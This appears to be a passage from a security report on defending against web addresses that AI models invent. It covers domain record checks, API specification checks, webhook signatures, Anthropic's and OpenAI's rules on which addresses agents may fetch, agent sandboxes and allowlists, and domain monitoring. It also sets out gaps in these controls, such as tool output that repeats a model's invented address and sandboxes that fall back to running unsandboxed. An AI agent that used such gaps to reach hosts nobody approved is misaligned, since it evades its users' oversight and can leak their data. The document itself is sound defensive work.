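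Without such a document, the user can start at the organisation's known home page and follow its links to the portal or developer documentation. A link back to the home page doesn't show that the portal or documentation is genuine, since any imitation can link to the real site. Official links can also be out of date. Pandex found company files that pointed to expired domains, so it also helps to check when the linked domain was registered.

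Anyone can look up that date through WHOIS or its successor RDAP, the public services for domain records. The record also lists the registrar (the company that sold the domain), the name servers that direct its traffic, and sometimes the owner. Unit 42 compares these details with the brand's usual pattern, and a user can do a simpler version by comparing the records of the known domain and the doubtful one. If a bank has held its main domain since 1998, a "customer portal" domain registered three weeks ago through a different registrar and with a hidden owner is very unlikely to be the bank's, though a real new product occasionally has a similar record.

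A domain's registration date is more useful than its owner's name. Many honest companies hide their names, as Mashood and Nabeel found with Cloudflare, and a dishonest registrant can enter a false one. A recent date is good evidence against a site that has supposedly been running for years. An old date is weaker evidence that a site is genuine, because domains change hands.

On shared platforms such as Google Sites these lookups don't help, so only a link from the organisation's own site can settle the matter.

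### Endpoints and webhooks, step by step

The firm in the earlier example wants a program to create invoices through the service at `example.com`, and a model has written the code. The address in the code may have the wrong path, service or host. The following steps catch different errors, so an address that passes one may still fail another.

1. Take the host from the provider's official specification. A specification in the OpenAPI format normally lists the service's base addresses, and the program should use one of those exactly. This catches a wrong host and a wrong service. The comparison has to cover the whole hostname, because `api.example.com.billing.test` contains the right name but belongs to whoever controls `billing.test`. The specification must itself come from the provider's known site, since a model can write a convincing one.

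2. Validate the method, path and parameters against that specification. This catches the wrong path, along with any parameters the endpoint doesn't accept. It misses calls that are valid but wrong for the task, like some of GPT-4o's in the test by Maninger and colleagues.

3. Run the code first with a dummy key and made-up customer details. If the host is wrong, its owner receives nothing of value. A real service should reject the key, so a successful reply is a warning that the server ignores keys or is not the service at all. A rejection proves less, because an attacker's server can pass the request on and return the real service's reply. Many providers also offer test accounts, which can reveal a valid call that does the wrong thing before it touches real records. A test account's key is a genuine credential, though, so it should wait until the host has passed the first step.

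4. Keep hosts in a settings file that somebody reviews. The program reads the address from there, and an automatic check rejects any new address written directly into the code. This catches a wrong host that a model introduces months later, in a change nobody thought of as touching the invoicing service. It works much like a lockfile, and it fails in the same way if the reviewer approves a plausible name without looking it up.

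5. Restrict each key to its service and to the operations the program needs. If a wrong host does receive the key, the attacker can then create invoices but perhaps not read old ones or delete them. Restricting the key doesn't protect the customer details in the request.

6. Verify the signature on incoming webhooks. The service and the firm share a secret, and the service uses it to calculate a short code for each message, typically like this:

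```
signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, timestamp + "." + body)
```

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose result nobody can work out without the secret. The firm's server repeats the calculation, rejects messages whose code doesn't match, and rejects old timestamps so that an attacker can't resend a genuine message. These checks catch false notices, such as one reporting a payment that was never made.

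Signatures don't prevent the opposite error, in which the service sends real notices to a stranger, who can read them. To guard against this, the firm has to copy the receiving address from its own records, send a test event and find the event in its own server's log. The service's record of a successful delivery is not enough, because an attacker's server can also confirm receipt.

A feature of Anthropic's Claude Code goes further than the fifth step by letting users "mask" a key, so that the commands the agent runs receive only a placeholder. All the commands' traffic passes through a program called a proxy, which puts in the real key only on requests to hosts that the user has listed for that key. A program that called a phantom domain would therefore send only the placeholder. If the user lists no hosts for a key, however, the proxy supplies it to every allowed host. The proxy also has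 to decrypt the traffic to make the substitution, and Anthropic still labels the decryption setting experimental.

### The provenance rule

An agent can fetch only addresses that came from the user, a search result or an approved source, and refuse any that the model composed. Because this rule depends only on where an address came from, nobody has to judge whether the address looks right. It blocks an invented domain even if an attacker has since registered it and put up a perfect copy of the real site.

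Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a version of this rule for developers who build on Claude. The tool opens only addresses already in the conversation, whether from the user's messages, earlier search or fetch results, or the results of tools the developer runs. Anthropic introduced the restriction to stop attackers from tricking the model into sending private data inside an address, but it also blocks invented addresses.

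Anthropic's newer documentation describes a rule that is stricter in some respects but has a gap. The fetch tool rejects an address that appears only in Claude's own output or in the developer's standing instructions. By default, though, it accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools, even when those results merely repeat text that Claude wrote. If Claude runs a command that prints an invented address, or gets an error message that quotes one, the fetch tool will then accept that address. Developers can close the gap with the `url_sources` setting, which can exclude the results of some or all tools. A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of excluded ones, because the latter doesn't cover tools the developer adds later.

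Willison (2025) had hoped the tool would open only addresses from the user's own prompts, but it also accepted other sources, including search results, which can contain attackers' pages. The fake Wells Fargo login page was a search result, so it would have satisfied the provenance rule.

OpenAI uses a different test for the same purpose. According to *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the company's agents automatically open an address only if a separate web crawler, which never sees users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise the agent looks for another source, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the address. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and partly because too many warnings teach people to click through them.

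This test stops an invented address as long as no crawler has found a page there. Once an attacker publishes a site at the address and the crawler visits it, the address can pass. Anthropic's rule would still reject it unless it appeared in a search or another accepted source. OpenAI promises only that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself, not that the page is trustworthy. When this safeguard, which OpenAI calls Safe Url, detects that an agent is about to send something from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the step.

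None of these rules covers an address that a person copies out of an answer. They also don't cover a program the agent writes, unless something else controls what that program can reach.

### Allowlists, sandboxes and approval prompts

An outbound allowlist is a list of hosts that an agent's commands may contact. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a separate machine, that keeps those commands from getting around the list. With both in place, a script that calls a phantom domain can't connect, no matter how the address got into the script.

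The defaults in the table come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Agent internet access*, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* and another Anthropic source, and GitHub.

| Agent | Network access by default | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Off; asks before a command uses the network | Once the user turns access on, it is unrestricted unless they also turn on domain rules |
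| Codex in the cloud | Off while the agent works | Set-up scripts have full access |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Sandbox off; ordinary permission rules apply | When on, it covers shell commands but not the built-in web tools or outside tool servers |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Package registries, GitHub and other listed hosts | Traffic to GitHub and to connected services bypasses the list |
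| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, with a recommended list | Doesn't cover outside tool servers or set-up steps |

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, offers a similar choice of three levels in Kiro's *Internet Access*, from connected services only to the open internet.

Claude Code is the exception on the user's own machine. Once the user turns on its sandbox, the list of allowed hosts starts empty and Claude Code asks about each new host. But if a required component is missing, it runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. On Windows, the sandbox runs only inside a Linux environment. Anthropic runs a separate safety check on each domain for the built-in fetch tool, but a setting can turn this check off.

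The ready-made lists include the registries so that agents can install packages. An agent limited to such a list can't reach most phantom domains, but it can still install a slopsquatted package from PyPI or npm, or fetch an invented GitHub repository that an attacker has registered. A host list and the package checks therefore cover different attacks.

Lists of allowed domains can also be wider than they look. OpenAI's published ready-made list for Codex in the cloud includes `google.com` and `azure.com`. If those entries cover subdomains, they allow access to pages that customers have put on Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Whether an entry covers subdomains depends on the product. For Copilot, `example.com` covers every subdomain, but for Codex on the user's computer it covers only that exact host. Anthropic also warns about lookalike letters, since a domain with a Cyrillic "а" can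 look identical on screen to the Latin one.

Codex in the cloud can also limit requests to `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, which normally read data. This stops a script from creating an invoice or posting a build log in the usual way, but the script can still leak data in the address of a `GET` request.

An approval prompt depends on the judgement of the person who answers it. A developer who sees a plausible hostname in the middle of a long task has little reason to refuse it, and one of the answers in Claude Code also allows the host in future sessions. Sometimes a model reviews the request instead of a person. Codex can send approval requests to a second AI agent, and in Claude Code's auto mode a separate model reviews the hosts that Claude asks for. A second model may catch suspicious behaviour, but it can also find the same invented name plausible, as the names shared by Churilov's five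 models suggest.

Companies can avoid the prompt by deciding in advance which hosts to allow. Claude Code has a strict setting that blocks every unlisted host without prompting the user. For its own staff, OpenAI uses a centrally managed file that allows expected hosts, blocks others and requires approval for the rest. It also limits web search to stored copies of pages.

### One unknown host, followed through

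Suppose, as in Unit 42's webhook scenario, a developer asks an agent to notify the team whenever a build finishes, without naming a service. The agent writes a script that sends the build log and an access token to `https://hooks.build-alerts.test/v1/events`. Nobody can register a name ending in `.test`, but suppose an attacker has registered this one. The controls apply in roughly the following order.

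1. The agent tries to read the service's documentation at the new host. Under the provenance rule the fetch fails, because the address appears only in the agent's own output. An agent that skips the documentation gets past this control.
2. The developer asks which account the notifications belong to. There is none, since nobody on the team has signed up for the service. Real notification services usually issue a unique address to each customer, so this question alone should end the matter.
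3. If the developer is still unsure, a lookup shows that the domain is 19 days old, and no known company site links to it. The provider's official specification, which should list the host, can't be found.
4. The agent runs the script to test it. Codex stops to ask for network access, and Claude Code asks about the host if its sandbox is on. Copilot's firewall blocks the request and reports the address and the command in the pull request, the page where colleagues review the change. A careless "yes" gets past a prompt but not past a strict allowlist.
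5. The agent proposes the finished script as a change to the project. A check on the settings file flags the new host, and a reviewer has another chance to ask about it.
6. The build system runs the script every night. The agent's sandbox no longer applies here, because the agent isn't running the script, so the build system needs its own allowlist. If it has none, the log reaches the attacker, although a masked or tightly restricted token limits the further damage.

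The last step is the easiest to overlook. A company may restrict its agents carefully but then run the code they wrote on a server that can contact any host.

### What experiments have covered

Most of the advice here is based on how domains and web requests work, and little of it on experiments with addresses that models invented. The specification check has the most direct support, because Maninger and colleagues found that restricting models to the specification removed invented endpoints in their tests. Those tasks came with a known service, so they didn't test whether a model picks the right host.

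For agents, the closest evidence comes from Bagmar and Saraf, who found mixed results when they tested whether a checkpoint before commands catches an untrusted server. They tested package servers named in a project's files, not hosts the agent had made up. The HalluSquatting experiments support taking addresses from a search, but the researchers didn't test a tool that refused all other addresses.

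The vendors' documentation describes how their controls work but doesn't report how often the controls stop a wrong host or how often users approve one. OpenAI, for example, is concerned that frequent warnings make people careless but gives no figures. Researchers could test the controls by harmlessly registering a few invented hosts, giving agents ordinary tasks that lead to them, and counting the connections under each setting.

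### Registering or watching invented domains

A brand's owner can also register the invented domains before an attacker does. Netcraft considers this impractical because models can always produce new variations. Cost is not the main obstacle. Unit 42's disputed total of 250,000 unregistered domains averages about 274 for each of its 913 brands. At $10 a domain, that is less than $3,000 a year per brand. If only the 87,630 wholly invented addresses lead to registrable domains, the average is below 100 domains per brand.

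But those names came from two small models, and other models or questions would produce different ones. The owner would also have to renew every name indefinitely, since anyone can claim a domain that lapses. It makes more sense to register only the few names that several models repeat even at low temperatures. Nobody has measured how much of the traffic from models' answers these names would catch.

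For the rest, Unit 42 proposes checking new domain registrations against a watch list, as it did in its own study. When someone registers a listed name, Unit 42 examines the owner's details and the site's content to decide whether the domain is malicious. A brand could also check the public logs of newly issued certificates, which often show a new site's name before the site has visitors.

Unit 42 noticed the fake postal app's domain within hours, which is much faster than waiting for victims to report a site. But monitoring doesn't prevent the registration, and the attackers also had their pages ready within hours. Somebody still has to block the domain or get it taken down. Palo Alto Networks can block it for its own customers, but other users depend on their own filters receiving the warning in time.
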